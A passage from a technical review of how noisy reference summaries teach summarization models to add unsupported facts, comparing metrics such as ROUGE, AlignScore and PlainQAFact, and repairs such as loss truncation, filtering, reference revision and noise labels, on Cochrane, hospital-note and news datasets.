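| Addition | What someone would need to check it | Acceptable under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Third molars are wisdom teeth | A dictionary | Yes |
| Very preterm birth means birth before 34 weeks | A medical reference work, and the review's own definition | Probably |
| Mr Juncker is President of the European Commission | Public records from the time of the article | Unclear |
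| The patient probably has a peptic ulcer | The symptoms in the transcript and medical knowledge | Unclear |
| Take 1000 mg of metformin twice a day | This patient's prescription | No |
| The evidence is current to May 2016 | The review or its full abstract | No |

The rule has only two categories, and the unclear cases don't fit either one. The office Juncker held is a public fact, but it concerns one man at one time. The diagnosis combines general knowledge with facts in the source, so whether to accept it depends on how strongly the symptoms suggest it.

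A statement's wording is also a poor guide to its category. Llama 2 described raloxifene as a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. This reads like background, but the abstract described a study in rats testing whether the drug had that effect. The model stated the effect under study as a general fact.

Advice can mislead in the same way. Hegselmann and colleagues' protocol treats "Limit your use of stairs" as an error if the doctors had encouraged the patient to move, even though the advice sounds harmless. They are more lenient about their finetuned Llama model's summary of a synthetic case, writing that all of its hallucinations except the word "mild" could be considered reasonable advice. One of these was the metformin dose. A dose that is reasonable for a typical patient may still be wrong for this one, so the protocol seems a better guide here than their comment.

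The two kinds of addition also affect training differently. A model can learn to add the definition of "very preterm" when the term appears in a source, because the two occur together in many texts. It has no comparable way to learn the search date from the shortened abstract. A reference that contains both statements therefore teaches the model a useful habit along with a harmful one, and a filter that drops the whole reference removes the useful example as well as the harmful one.

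### How scoring against references rewards imitation

If references contain unsupported statements, models that make the same kind of statements will score higher on similarity to those references. Cao and colleagues' models, for example, scored higher on ROUGE after training on noisier pairs. Hegselmann and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared models given very different numbers of doctor-written discharge instructions. LED-large, a version of BART for long texts, had trained on by far the most.

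| Model | Doctor-written examples | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-large | 80,140 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 40.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 38.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | None | 38.3 | 21.5 |

ROUGE-1 measures the words two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they have in common. The ROUGE ranking reversed when two medical students rated summaries of 20 hospital stays without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 did best on all five qualities, including consistency with the source. LED-large, this time trained on 20,942 examples, had a median consistency rating of 3 out of 5, the same as the doctors' own instructions.

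Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the result to LED-large reproducing the doctors' summaries most closely, including their shortcomings. This is probably right, but unsupported content is only part of the explanation. LED-large wrote much shorter summaries than GPT-4 and had learned the doctors' usual phrases, and both affect ROUGE. GPT-4 was also a far more capable model, and the short source lowered the doctors' own consistency ratings.

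Similarity to a reference can be a poor guide to quality, even when experts write the references for the purpose. In a 2023 Text Retrieval Conference competition, systems rewrote biomedical abstracts in plain language, sentence by sentence. Each test abstract had four expert-written versions for comparison (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*), and science writers judged part of the output by hand. The table shows the six systems in the second round of judging.

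| System | ROUGE-1 | Overall manual score |
|---|---|---|
| PLABA_1 | 53.3 | 94.6 |
| PLABA_4 | 71.9 | 92.6 |
| PLABA_5 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| BoschAI_2 | 72.6 | 91.3 |
| BeeManc_4 | 59.5 | 91.0 |
| MasonNLP_2 | 61.0 | 88.3 |

PLABA_1 had the lowest ROUGE score and the highest manual score. It was a version of GPT-3.5 that the organisers prompted without training examples, so it had not learned the style of the references. Among the other five systems, those with higher ROUGE scores generally also scored higher manually. ROUGE may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing systems that have learned to write in a similar way, but much less useful for comparing finetuned models with prompted ones.

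The judges also scored the expert-written versions. Compared with the average for those versions, PLABA_1 scored higher on accuracy, which combines completeness and faithfulness (97.7 vs. 96.2), lower on simplicity (91.5 vs. 93.6), and almost the same overall (94.6 vs. 94.9). A model that is more accurate than the experts can't score higher for it on a measure that treats the experts' text as the ideal.

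The accuracy scores come from three sentences in each of 40 abstracts, so they could easily miss rare but serious errors. For example, Ondov and colleagues report that PLABA_1, when asked to rewrite the second sentence of an abstract, also invented the rest of the study, including consistent but fictional numbers.

Readers also sometimes prefer a model's summary to a Cochrane author's. *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) is a randomised trial that compared the published summaries of 18 reviews with summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote for the same reviews. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group and two laypeople assessed every summary without knowing its author. They preferred ChatGPT's summaries for submission by 64% to 36%, and rated them about one point higher out of ten for information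 and detail and two points higher for readability.

The trial is good evidence that a published plain language summary can be improved. It is much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a summary can seem informative, detailed and readable even with a false date. The editorial assessors also used a checklist drawn from Cochrane's guidelines, which ask for a search date. Unless they checked the date against the review, an invented date could satisfy such a checklist as well as a real one.

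### Scoring against the source

An alternative is to compare the output with its source instead of the reference. A summary then loses no points for omitting a search date that the source doesn't give, and should lose points for inventing one. This method removes the incentive to imitate the additions in references and also works when no reference exists.

But a strict comparison with the source penalises useful additions along with harmful ones. The bed rest summary would lose points for defining very preterm birth and for giving the correct search date. A model could score higher on faithfulness than this summary only by leaving out something useful to readers.

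Source-based scores also favour copying. In Joseph and colleagues' trial summaries, Alpaca averaged an AlignScore of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for Llama 2. The medical students also rated Alpaca's account of the trials the most accurate, so the metric ranked the models correctly. But Alpaca's summaries were harder to read than the abstracts, and a developer who used AlignScore alone would still have chosen it.

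You and Guo designed their metric, PlainQAFact, to treat explanations differently:

1. A classifier sorts each sentence of the summary into simplifications and explanations.
2. For an explanation, the system retrieves related passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference collection.
3. A language model picks out key phrases in the sentence, and another model writes questions to which they are the answers.
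4. A third model answers the questions from the abstract or, for an explanation, from the abstract and the retrieved passages.
5. The system compares the two sets of answers and scores the sentence by how well they match.

The score for the whole summary is:

score = (s × nₛ + e × nₑ) ÷ (nₛ + nₑ)

Here s and e are the average scores for simplifications and explanations, and nₛ and nₑ are the numbers of each. If a summary explains that a bronchodilator opens the airways, the system can confirm this from a textbook even if the abstract never uses the word.

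PlainQAFact outperformed existing metrics on several datasets, according to You and Guo. But in two of these datasets, GPT-4o made the false sentences by altering true ones, and such errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own. The method also depends on its first step, which draws a distinction that the human annotators often disagreed about.

Retrieval helps only with general knowledge. Textbooks don't contain the date of the amnioinfusion review's search for trials. If a summary gives that date and the abstract lacks it, PlainQAFact cannot distinguish the correct date, 6 July 2016, from the incorrect one that BART generated, February 2019.

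The human judges in the 2023 competition scored the accuracy of explanations separately from faithfulness to the abstract, so a correct definition did not have to count as an error. Separate scores also let readers see whether a model explains terms well but invents results, or the reverse, which they could not tell from a single average.

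## Filtering out or discounting noisy training pairs

If a model learns to write unsupported statements from those in its reference summaries, the simplest fix is to train it on fewer such statements. A developer can delete noisy pairs or sentences before training, but has to find them first. Loss truncation avoids this search by ignoring examples with high training loss, which it treats as a sign of noise.

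### How loss truncation works

The usual loss has no upper limit, so a few references to which a model assigns almost no probability can affect training more than many ordinary ones. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) illustrate this in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* by fitting a single bell curve to numbers that mostly lie around zero, with a smaller group far to the right. The curve with the lowest loss peaks between the two groups, where there are hardly any numbers.

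They found a similar pattern in Gigaword, a dataset of news text paired with headlines. Of the 300 headlines they read, 35% contained facts missing from the paired text. One dates a Microsoft software release to Thursday, although the text gives no day. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with missing facts and 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the text.

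Their method has three steps:

1. Train on all the pairs with the usual loss. This is the warm-up.
2. Record recent losses and set a cutoff so that a chosen share of examples, c, lies above it.
3. For the rest of training, count the loss of any example above the cutoff as zero, so that it has no effect on the model's weights.

truncated loss = NLL if NLL < cutoff, otherwise 0

For Gigaword, they set c to 0.6, updated the cutoff every 10,000 examples, and used the first 100,000 of 200,000 training steps as the warm-up. Without a warm-up, the losses would be a poor guide to which examples are noisy, because an untrained model predicts every example badly. The warm-up also lets the model learn fluent wording from references that contain invented facts. But the model could learn unwanted patterns at the same time. The Cochrane models learned the currency statement in a single pass through their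 data, so a model might learn it even during a short warm-up.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a mathematical justification. They measure how easily an ideal judge could tell a model's texts from human ones, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always), and prove that:

distance² ≤ ½ KL(remaining references ‖ model) + 2c + c²

The KL term is the amount by which the model's loss on the remaining references exceeds the lowest possible loss. Without truncation, it becomes infinite if the model gives any reference zero probability. Truncation can remove such references, but it adds two terms in c to the bound. These total 0.44 when c is 0.2 and 1.56 when c is 0.6, the setting used for Gigaword. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative at that setting. Even a small distance would not ensure faithfulness. If 35% of human headlines add facts, a model whose headlines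 were indistinguishable from human ones would add facts about as often.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The truncated model's headlines scored an average of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for the best version of the ordinary model. However, some of the improvement may come from how the truncated model's headlines were selected. Kang and Hashimoto generated several for each article and chose at random from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. They did not do this with the ordinary model.

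### Overlapping losses

Loss truncation works only if noisy references have clearly higher losses than clean ones. One unpredictable word can make up a large part of the loss for a headline, but very little of the loss for a much longer Cochrane reference.

Flores and Cohan plotted the losses of noisy and clean references after one epoch, and the two distributions overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them cleanly. Most tokens in a reference are not entities, and those tokens largely determine its average loss. Noisy Cochrane references have a higher average loss than clean ones, but the gap is much larger than a date alone could produce, so most of it must have another cause.

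Wording can affect a reference's loss, whether or not the source supports its content. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) points out that a low probability can mean that the text could reasonably continue in many ways, even when the data is fine. A review author who explains a supported result in an unusual way may therefore produce a high-loss reference, while one who adds an unsupported search date in standard wording may produce a low-loss reference.

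With Flores and Cohan's figures for all five corpora, we can check how much the overlap matters. The last column below gives the relative fall in the share of outputs with an unsupported entity when they replaced ordinary finetuning with loss truncation.

| Dataset | Average loss, noisy references | Average loss, clean references | Ratio | Relative fall in outputs with an unsupported entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
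| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 87% |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.5 | 38% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.2 | 14% |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 1.1 | 6% |

Except for ASSET, the datasets are in the same order in the last two columns. This is what we would expect if the method depends on the gap between the losses, but five datasets with one training run each are not much evidence. MedEasi may have the largest ratio because some of its references are paired with the wrong source, which makes nearly every word in them hard to predict.

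### Scoring only the entities

Since the loss on entities separates noisy from clean references better than the loss on other words, Flores and Cohan tried a version of loss truncation that decides by entities alone. Software marks the entities in each reference, and the training procedure adds up the loss on those tokens:

score = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over entity tokens only

If the score is below the cutoff, the model trains on the whole reference, including the words that are not entities. Otherwise, it does not train on the reference.

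The minus sign is missing from the score in both the preprint and Flores and Cohan's published version. This must be a misprint, because leaving out the sign would reverse the method. If one reference has a single entity with a probability of 0.9 and another has a single date with a probability of 1/60, their scores without the minus sign are −0.1 and −4.1. With a cutoff of −1, the model would train on the reference with the unpredictable date and ignore the other. The paper's text also describes the score as a sum of losses, which requires the minus sign.

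Even with the right sign, the sum has a weakness, because it grows with the number of entities. At the average Cochrane losses of 0.33 per supported entity token and 1.59 per unsupported one, a reference with 20 supported tokens would score about 6.6. A reference with two supported tokens and a two-token date missing from the source would score about 3.8. If the code follows the formula, the method would ignore the clean reference first and favour references with few details of any kind. Averaging over the entity tokens would avoid this.

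### Results on the Cochrane corpus

Flores and Cohan compared both kinds of truncation with their two filters, which delete either noisy sentences or whole noisy pairs. The table gives the results for BART on the Cochrane test set.

| Training method | Outputs with an unsupported entity | ROUGE-L | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 69.3% | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% | 37.6 | 36.2 |
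| Entity-only truncation | 20.6% | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Noisy sentences dropped | 42.1% | 33.7 | 38.6 |
| Noisy pairs dropped | 37.1% | 31.9 | 38.5 |

SARI compares the words that a simplification adds, keeps and deletes with those in the reference. All four repairs reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported entity, and with 480 test examples, the reductions are much larger than sampling error could explain. The differences among ordinary loss truncation and the two kinds of cleaning are small enough to be due to chance.

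Entity-only truncation had by far the lowest rate, but it also halved ROUGE-L, a fall of 23 points. Leaving out currency statements should lower ROUGE somewhat, but they are only a small part of a reference, so a fall this large suggests that the model also left out a lot of supported content. The QuestEval results are consistent with this. QuestEval is a faithfulness score based on answering questions, and it can also penalize a summary for leaving out source content. It was lowest for entity-only truncation, at 0.431, and highest for ordinary finetuning, at 0.543.

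Writing less would lower the hallucination rate even if no entity became more reliable, because an output with fewer entities has fewer chances to contain an unsupported one. If each entity were equally likely to be unsupported, halving the number of entities per output would reduce the rate from 69.3% to about 45%, which is close to the rate for ordinary loss truncation. Flores and Cohan do not report how many entities or words the outputs contained, so it is unclear how much of each improvement comes from better-supported entities.

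It is also unclear how many references were excluded by truncation. The settings list an "80% truncate rate" for both methods on this corpus. The introduction uses a cutoff at the 80th percentile as an example, which would exclude the worst fifth. Since 68% of Cochrane references are noisy, excluding a fifth would leave 60% of the rest noisy even if the ranking were perfect. If 80% is instead the share excluded, each model was trained on only about 700 pairs once truncation began.

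Of the four repaired models, only the one trained without noisy sentences still wrote dates for the amnioinfusion review. The outputs without dates have other faults. The entity-only model used the meaningless phrase "transabdominal amniotics". The model trained without noisy pairs reported finding one trial, then described most trials in the review as low in quality. An entity check would probably miss this contradiction, and avoiding it would not improve a model's rate in the table.

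That model had only 245 pairs left to train on. Flores and Cohan did not train a comparison model on 245 randomly chosen pairs, so the effect of cleaner data is hard to separate from the effect of having so little data.

### Different results on other corpora

No single method was best across the five datasets. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity.

| Dataset | Ordinary finetuning | Loss truncation | Entity-only truncation | Noisy sentences dropped | Noisy pairs dropped |
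|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Loss truncation nearly eliminated unsupported entities on MedEasi, but SARI fell from 40.5 to 32.6. SARI is low when a model leaves its source unchanged, so this model may have avoided errors mainly by copying.

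Entity-only truncation worked well on ASSET, where the gap in loss between supported and unsupported entities is largest. Its effect on SARI and ROUGE-L there is unknown, because the paper reports the same scores for this method on ASSET as on MedEasi (37.9 and 45.1), probably through a copying error. On XSum the method made almost no difference. Unsupported entities have a lower loss than supported ones in that dataset, so ignoring references with high-loss entities will tend to exclude the wrong ones.

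On CNN/DailyMail, dropping noisy sentences cut the rate by more than half, while dropping noisy pairs hardly changed it. Neither set of training references should contain any unsupported entity that the software could detect, so the amount of detected noise cannot explain the difference. Dropping sentences also shortens the references, and a model that learns to write shorter summaries will include fewer entities. But ROUGE-L rose from 29.9 to 34.5, so the shorter references did not make the outputs less like the test references.

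Flores and Cohan also applied loss truncation to Flan-T5, a newer model from Google. On the Cochrane corpus, 39.6% of its outputs had an unsupported entity, slightly less than for BART. On CNN/DailyMail the rate was 25.7%, less than half of BART's 58.8%. They do not report results for Flan-T5 without truncation, so the improvement may come entirely from switching from BART to Flan-T5.

### Ignoring individual words

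A training procedure can also ignore individual words in a reference and learn from the rest. Goyal and colleagues trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the tokens with the highest losses for another 5,000. For comparison, they trained another model that ignored the half of the summaries with the highest average losses.

The model that ignored tokens made fewer factual errors than ordinary BART, as measured by an automatic classifier. Its ROUGE scores were similar, and it copied about as little. The model that ignored whole summaries did not improve. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an XSum summary may have three or four wrong words out of 20, and that averaging over all 20 makes them hard to detect.

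In one example, the reference summary names the rugby player Jack Lam, but the article gives only his surname. The procedure ignored "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018", none of which the article supports. It also ignored "Bristol" for a while, although the article names the club.

*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) describes a softer method, which adds a "reject" option to the model's vocabulary during training. When the model cannot predict an entity, it can lower its loss by assigning probability to this option instead of learning the entity. A penalty on high rejection probabilities keeps the model from rejecting everything.

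These methods suit sentences that would still be complete without the unsupported word, such as one that could call the player Lam instead of Jack Lam. They suit the currency statement less well, because a procedure that ignored only the date would still train the model to write "The evidence is current to", and a date is by far the most natural continuation. Nobody seems to have tested this on the Cochrane corpus, but a similar method had little success with hospital notes.

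### Filtering hospital notes

Adams and colleagues tested truncation and filtering on the MIMIC-III hospital summaries, in which 59% of reference sentences failed their test for support. They finetuned a version of Longformer, a model built for long inputs, and measured the share of entities in its outputs that were unsupported. Flores and Cohan instead measured the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity.

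Their main filter removed a pair if more than 10% of the entities in the reference were unsupported, or if too few of the reference's words appeared in the source. A simpler filter removed pairs whose source had no admission note, the document that records why a patient came to hospital. They also tried ignoring the loss on unsupported entities while training on the rest of each reference. Entailment below is the share of output sentences that a medical inference classifier judged to follow from the source, and coverage is the share of the supported entities in the reference that also appeared in the output.

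| Training method | Unsupported entities | Entailment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original references | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Loss on unsupported entities ignored | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Pairs without an admission note removed | 20.1% | 61.6% | 41.2% |
| Poorly supported pairs removed | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |

Loss truncation barely changed the entity rate, even after Adams and colleagues searched for the best settings (a warm-up of 2,000 steps and a drop fraction of 0.6). They suggest this was because the model had fewer examples to learn from, because it did not unlearn habits from the warm-up, and because the loss is a weaker sign of unfaithfulness than a direct check of the entities.

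The comparison with their main filter supports the last explanation. Both methods discard whole references from the same dataset, but only the main filter, which checks support, halved the rate. The dataset evidently contained a better-supported group of references that filtering by loss did not isolate. The main filter has some advantage in this comparison because it uses the same entity matching as the score, but it also scored higher with the entailment classifier.

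Ignoring only the unsupported entities during training helped a little. A reference that reads "the patient was started on" followed by an unsupported drug still teaches the model to begin such a sentence, even if the drug's name is ignored. Adams and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of identifying which tokens are at fault when so much of a reference is unsupported.

An experienced clinician also rated ten summaries from each of two models, one trained on all the references and one on those that passed the main filter. Filtering raised the average consistency rating from 1.5 to 3.2 out of 5, and relevance from 2.2 to 2.8. Fluency fell from 3.9 to 3.3, and one of the filtered model's summaries contained the misspelling "eqaul" and a missing word. Adams and colleagues attribute the drop in fluency to the smaller training set. With ten summaries per model and one rater,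 the gain in consistency is much more convincing than the smaller changes.

### Selecting the best-supported abstracts

Filtering loses less when a dataset is large enough to do without most of its pairs. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues took 100,000 articles from PMC-Large, their collection of biomedical papers, and used AlignScore to rate how well each article supported its abstract. They finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs, another on 5,000 random pairs and a third on all 100,000. They scored each model's summaries of the same 500 test articles.

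| Training pairs | AlignScore | SummaC | G-Eval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 0.825 | 0.392 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| 5,000 with the highest AlignScore | 0.883 | 0.398 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| All 100,000 | 0.828 | 0.391 | 0.874 | 0.935 |

The 5,000 selected pairs beat the full set on every metric except G-Eval. G-Eval also covers coherence and relevance, which a model may need more examples to learn. Selection lowered the G-Eval score when Paraskevopoulou and colleagues kept only 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, but raised it when they kept 5,000 or 10,000.

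The AlignScore result is partly circular. A model trained on abstracts that AlignScore rates highly should learn whatever AlignScore rewards, which includes copying from the source as well as faithfulness. A smaller experiment shows how large this problem could be. From a pool of 5,000 pairs, Paraskevopoulou and colleagues selected the best 1,000 by each of the four metrics and trained a model on each selection. The table gives the difference between each model's scores and those of a model trained on 1,000 random pairs.

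| Metric used for selection | Change in AlignScore | Change in SummaC | Change in G-Eval | Change in FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | +0.038 | +0.011 | +0.008 | +0.011 |
| SummaC | +0.007 | +0.026 | −0.012 | −0.013 |
| G-Eval | +0.007 | +0.005 | +0.017 | 0.000 |
| FineSurE | +0.022 | +0.018 | +0.003 | +0.007 |

Scores on every metric except FineSurE improved most for the model trained on data selected by that same metric. A developer who used SummaC for both selection and scoring would have reported an improvement, even though the model's G-Eval and FineSurE scores both got worse.

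AlignScore does better on this test, because selecting with it also improved the other three scores. In the larger experiment, it raised FineSurE from 0.913 with random selection to 0.957. If FineSurE measures the share of sentences without an error, the share with an error fell by about half, from 8.7% to 4.3%. FineSurE and AlignScore agreed only weakly about the original abstracts, so the gain is unlikely to come entirely from overlap between the two metrics.

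Both metrics may still favour summaries that stay close to the article's wording, and Paraskevopoulou and colleagues had no human ratings to rule this out. They trained each model once, and the SummaC differences in the larger experiment are small enough that another run might reverse them. They also acknowledge that selecting by an automatic metric may make the training data less diverse.

### When discarding data works

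Adams and colleagues argue that filters have mostly succeeded on news because news datasets are large. An earlier entity filter left 855,000 pairs in Newsroom, a collection of news articles and summaries, and 135,000 in XSum. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues kept the best 5% of pairs, a rule that leaves 5,000 out of 100,000. The same rule would leave only about 180 of the 3,568 Cochrane training pairs. Deleting single sentences is more practical for a corpus of that size, provided the software correctly identifies the unsupported ones.

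The method for finding noise matters as much as the amount of data. Checking directly whether the source supports the reference worked on the hospital notes, where loss truncation failed. Loss truncation needs no such check, so it is useful when no suitable software exists, but it probably works only if the noisy references are hard to predict throughout. That makes it a reasonable choice for references paired with the wrong source, but it is poorly suited to catching an unsupported date in a stock sentence.

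The currency statement is worded regularly enough that a simple search should find most examples. A developer could delete those sentences from the references and keep nearly every pair. A model trained on the edited references should rarely invent a date, but it would have no examples of when to report one, so it would probably leave out the correct search date even when given a full abstract that includes it.

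## Rewriting references, restoring sources and training on preferences

Some repairs keep noisy training pairs instead of discarding them. Developers can rewrite a reference to fit its source, label it by how noisy it is, or restore information missing from the source. They can also stop training on references and instead train on comparisons between a model's own summaries.

### Rewriting unsupported sentences

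Filtering halved the share of unsupported entities in the MIMIC-III hospital summaries, but it kept only about 6,000 of 45,000 references. The main proposal in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* is to rewrite the unsupported sentences instead. Adams and colleagues had no examples of unsupported sentences with corrected versions beside them. They therefore damaged good sentences and trained a model to repair them:

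1. **Align.** For each reference sentence, software picks the source sentence closest in meaning. It then adds others that cover the words still poorly matched, usually stopping at five.
2. **Classify.** The test for support described earlier picks out the sentences to rewrite.
3. **Corrupt.** A version of BART rewrites each supported sentence after losing a stretch of its text and some of its entities. It fills the gaps with related entities from similar sentences. In the results, 38% of entities are unsupported, close to the 40% in the real references.
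4. **Learn to undo the corruption.** A second model, the reviser, receives a corrupted sentence with the aligned source sentences and learns to write the original. Sometimes it receives an unrelated sentence from the same reference instead, so it also learns to discard its input and write from the source.
5. **Generate and rank.** For each unsupported sentence, the reviser writes ten versions that copy different amounts from the source. The version with the highest BERTScore precision goes into the reference.

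The reviser also trains on bad revisions, such as a second corrupted version of the sentence. Its loss is:

loss = −ln p(good revision) − ln(1 − p(bad revision))

The paper omits the minus sign from the first term. This must be a misprint, because without the sign the loss would fall as good revisions became less probable.

The last step matters most. When Adams and colleagues had the reviser write a single version with no control over copying, the share of summary sentences that followed from the source fell from 76.3% to 62.5%. Leaving out the corrupted sentences lowered it only to 72.1%.

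The method can miss errors in its own revisions. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the revision seems to have replaced an unsupported statement with a contradicted one. In the reference, a patient with a cough received two cough medicines, which do not appear in the aligned notes. The revision drops the medicines and adds that she was on BiPAP, a breathing mask, when she arrived on the ward. Adams and colleagues present this as supported. The notes do mention BiPAP, but according to them, staff took her off it before the transfer and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen.

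Such errors may be rare, because models trained on the rewritten references did far better on every automatic measure (the same measures as for filtering).

| References used to train Longformer | Unsupported entities | Entailment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by the closest source sentence | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, best-matching version chosen | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
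| Rewritten, with a penalty for copying | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Coverage also rose, so the model did not improve by leaving information out. This is probably because rewriting removed nearly all the unsupported entities from the training references while keeping about as many supported ones. An original reference has 50 entities on average, of which about 30 are supported, while a rewritten one has 29, nearly all supported. BART also improved, with its share of unsupported entities falling from 38.9% to 7.3%.

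The 3.8% figure probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because the entity software used to score the outputs also helped select which sentences to rewrite, and BERTScore was used to select the revisions. But the entailment classifier was not used in either step, and its scores rose just as clearly.

The human evidence is limited to ten cases rated by one clinician, the same cases and clinician as in the ratings for filtering. The revised model in this test was the one with the copying penalty (5.6%), not the one that scored 3.8%. The clinician rated its consistency 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the model trained on filtered references, but that lead is too small to mean much with ten cases.

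Its coherence rating was 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the model trained on the original references. The reviser edits one sentence at a time, regardless of its place in the summary. One poorly rated output starts by saying that air under the skin has increased since an earlier examination, before explaining why the patient is in hospital, and ends by mentioning a repeat scan without giving the result. The ratings varied a lot, however, and this model had the most coherent summary in three of the ten cases.

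The method might suit plain language summaries less well. Choosing the version closest to the source would favour "hypertension" over "high blood pressure", which would undo the simplification that the model is supposed to learn from the reference.

A prompted language model could now replace much of this pipeline. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, had language models reason about types of factual error in news summaries and then correct them. The prompted models did about as well as finetuned editors, and further rounds gradually fixed errors that one round could not. But the study edited model outputs, so its results do not show how training on references edited this way would affect a model. When GPT-4 edited radiology reports, it left in many comparisons with earlier scans, so developers would have to check how much noise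 remains in the edited references.

### Labelling references by noise

Filippova left the WikiBio references unchanged and trained the model with a label for how noisy each one was. She scored the noise in each pair either by word overlap or by comparing a model given the fact box with one that was not. She then divided the scores into five levels and put the matching label at the start of each source. When the trained model writes about a new person, it always receives the label for the cleanest level.

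The training loss suggests why this could work. A model trained without labels can learn how often references add facts, but it has little information for predicting which ones will. The label provides that information, so the model can learn to add facts under one label and omit them under another.

Human raters judged 200 outputs from each model:

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Fact-box entries covered |
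|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Labels from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Labels from comparing two models | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |

The labelled models were more faithful and covered about as much of the fact box. The model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the pairs did less well because it left out more of the information. Evidently, models can still learn useful things from the noisy references, such as how to phrase a biography.

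The same idea barely worked when Adams and colleagues tried it on hospital notes. The share of unsupported entities fell from 36.8% to 36.5% with Longformer and rose from 38.9% to 40.3% with BART.

One possible reason is a shortage of clean references. About 38% of WikiBio references contain no extra information, so the cleanest fifth could be entirely clean. In the hospital data, fewer than 2,000 of the 45,000 references have no unsupported entities. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset did contain fairly clean examples that the label did not get the model to imitate. The 6,000 references that passed the filter had 96% of their entities supported on average, and training on them alone halved the rate.

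The link between noise and source may matter more. Adams and colleagues found that well-supported references tend to come from stays with more notes, so a model can partly predict from the notes how noisy the reference will be, and the label adds little. Asking for a clean summary of a stay with few notes also gives the model a combination it has rarely seen. Hospital references are also longer, averaging 370 tokens compared with a single sentence in WikiBio, and one label has to describe the whole reference. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

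Length would be a problem for the Cochrane corpus too, since a date is only a few tokens in a reference of 264 and would hardly change its noise score. A narrower label, marking only whether the reference contains a currency statement, might work better. A developer could add this label to each training source, then always request a summary without the statement when using the model. The model could learn to include the statement almost always when the label calls for it and almost never otherwise. This method would take little work and keep every training pair, but it is untested.

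### Putting the search date back into the source

A label can teach a model to leave the date out, but the right date has to come from the source. Reading the date gives a much lower training loss than guessing it, so training on complete abstracts strongly encourages a model to find the date and copy it.

The data for this already exists. *Readability Controllable Biomedical Document Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2022) collected 8,442 Cochrane abstracts with their plain language summaries. The abstracts average 721 words, so many would exceed BART's limit of 1,024 tokens, but newer models can take much longer inputs.

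Cochrane-sections avoids long inputs by working section by section. Bakker and Kamps assigned 15 summary sentences in their test set to the search methods by hand, and their automatic method assigned 14 of those 15 to the same place, so the source text should support most search dates in the summaries.

Researchers do not appear to have used any of these corpora to measure how often a model then gives the correct search date. Bakker and Kamps left training simplification models on Cochrane-sections to future work. The closest evidence still comes from chest X-rays, where a model trained with earlier scans invented far fewer comparisons when it was given no earlier scan.

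That model still made some, and complete Cochrane abstracts could cause a similar problem. If nearly every training source gives a search date, the model never learns what to do without one. Given a shortened abstract or a report of a single trial, it might invent a date as before. It should help to add some pairs with the search section removed from the source and the currency statement removed from the reference, because references would then give a date only when their sources do.

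Restoring the abstract would still leave some reference sentences unsupported. Bakker and Kamps (2024), in *Cochrane-auto*, compared ten randomly chosen references from the shortened corpus with their sources. Of 98 reference sentences, 30 had no match in the source. Two of these were elaborations, and the other 28 contained information from the full review. In this small sample, using the full review as the source would leave only about 2% of the sentences unsupported.

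A complete abstract seems to fall well short of that. In the corpus that Joseph and colleagues built, 28% of summary sentences had no match, although this figure includes the opening parts of the summaries, where explanations are common. The search date seems unusually easy to restore.

Cochrane-auto instead removes unmatched sentences from the references. BART trained on the resulting documents scored lower on SARI than BART trained on the original references (31.6 compared with 34.1). A second system scored higher, at 35.5. It first predicts whether to copy, rephrase, split, merge or delete each source sentence, then carries out that plan.

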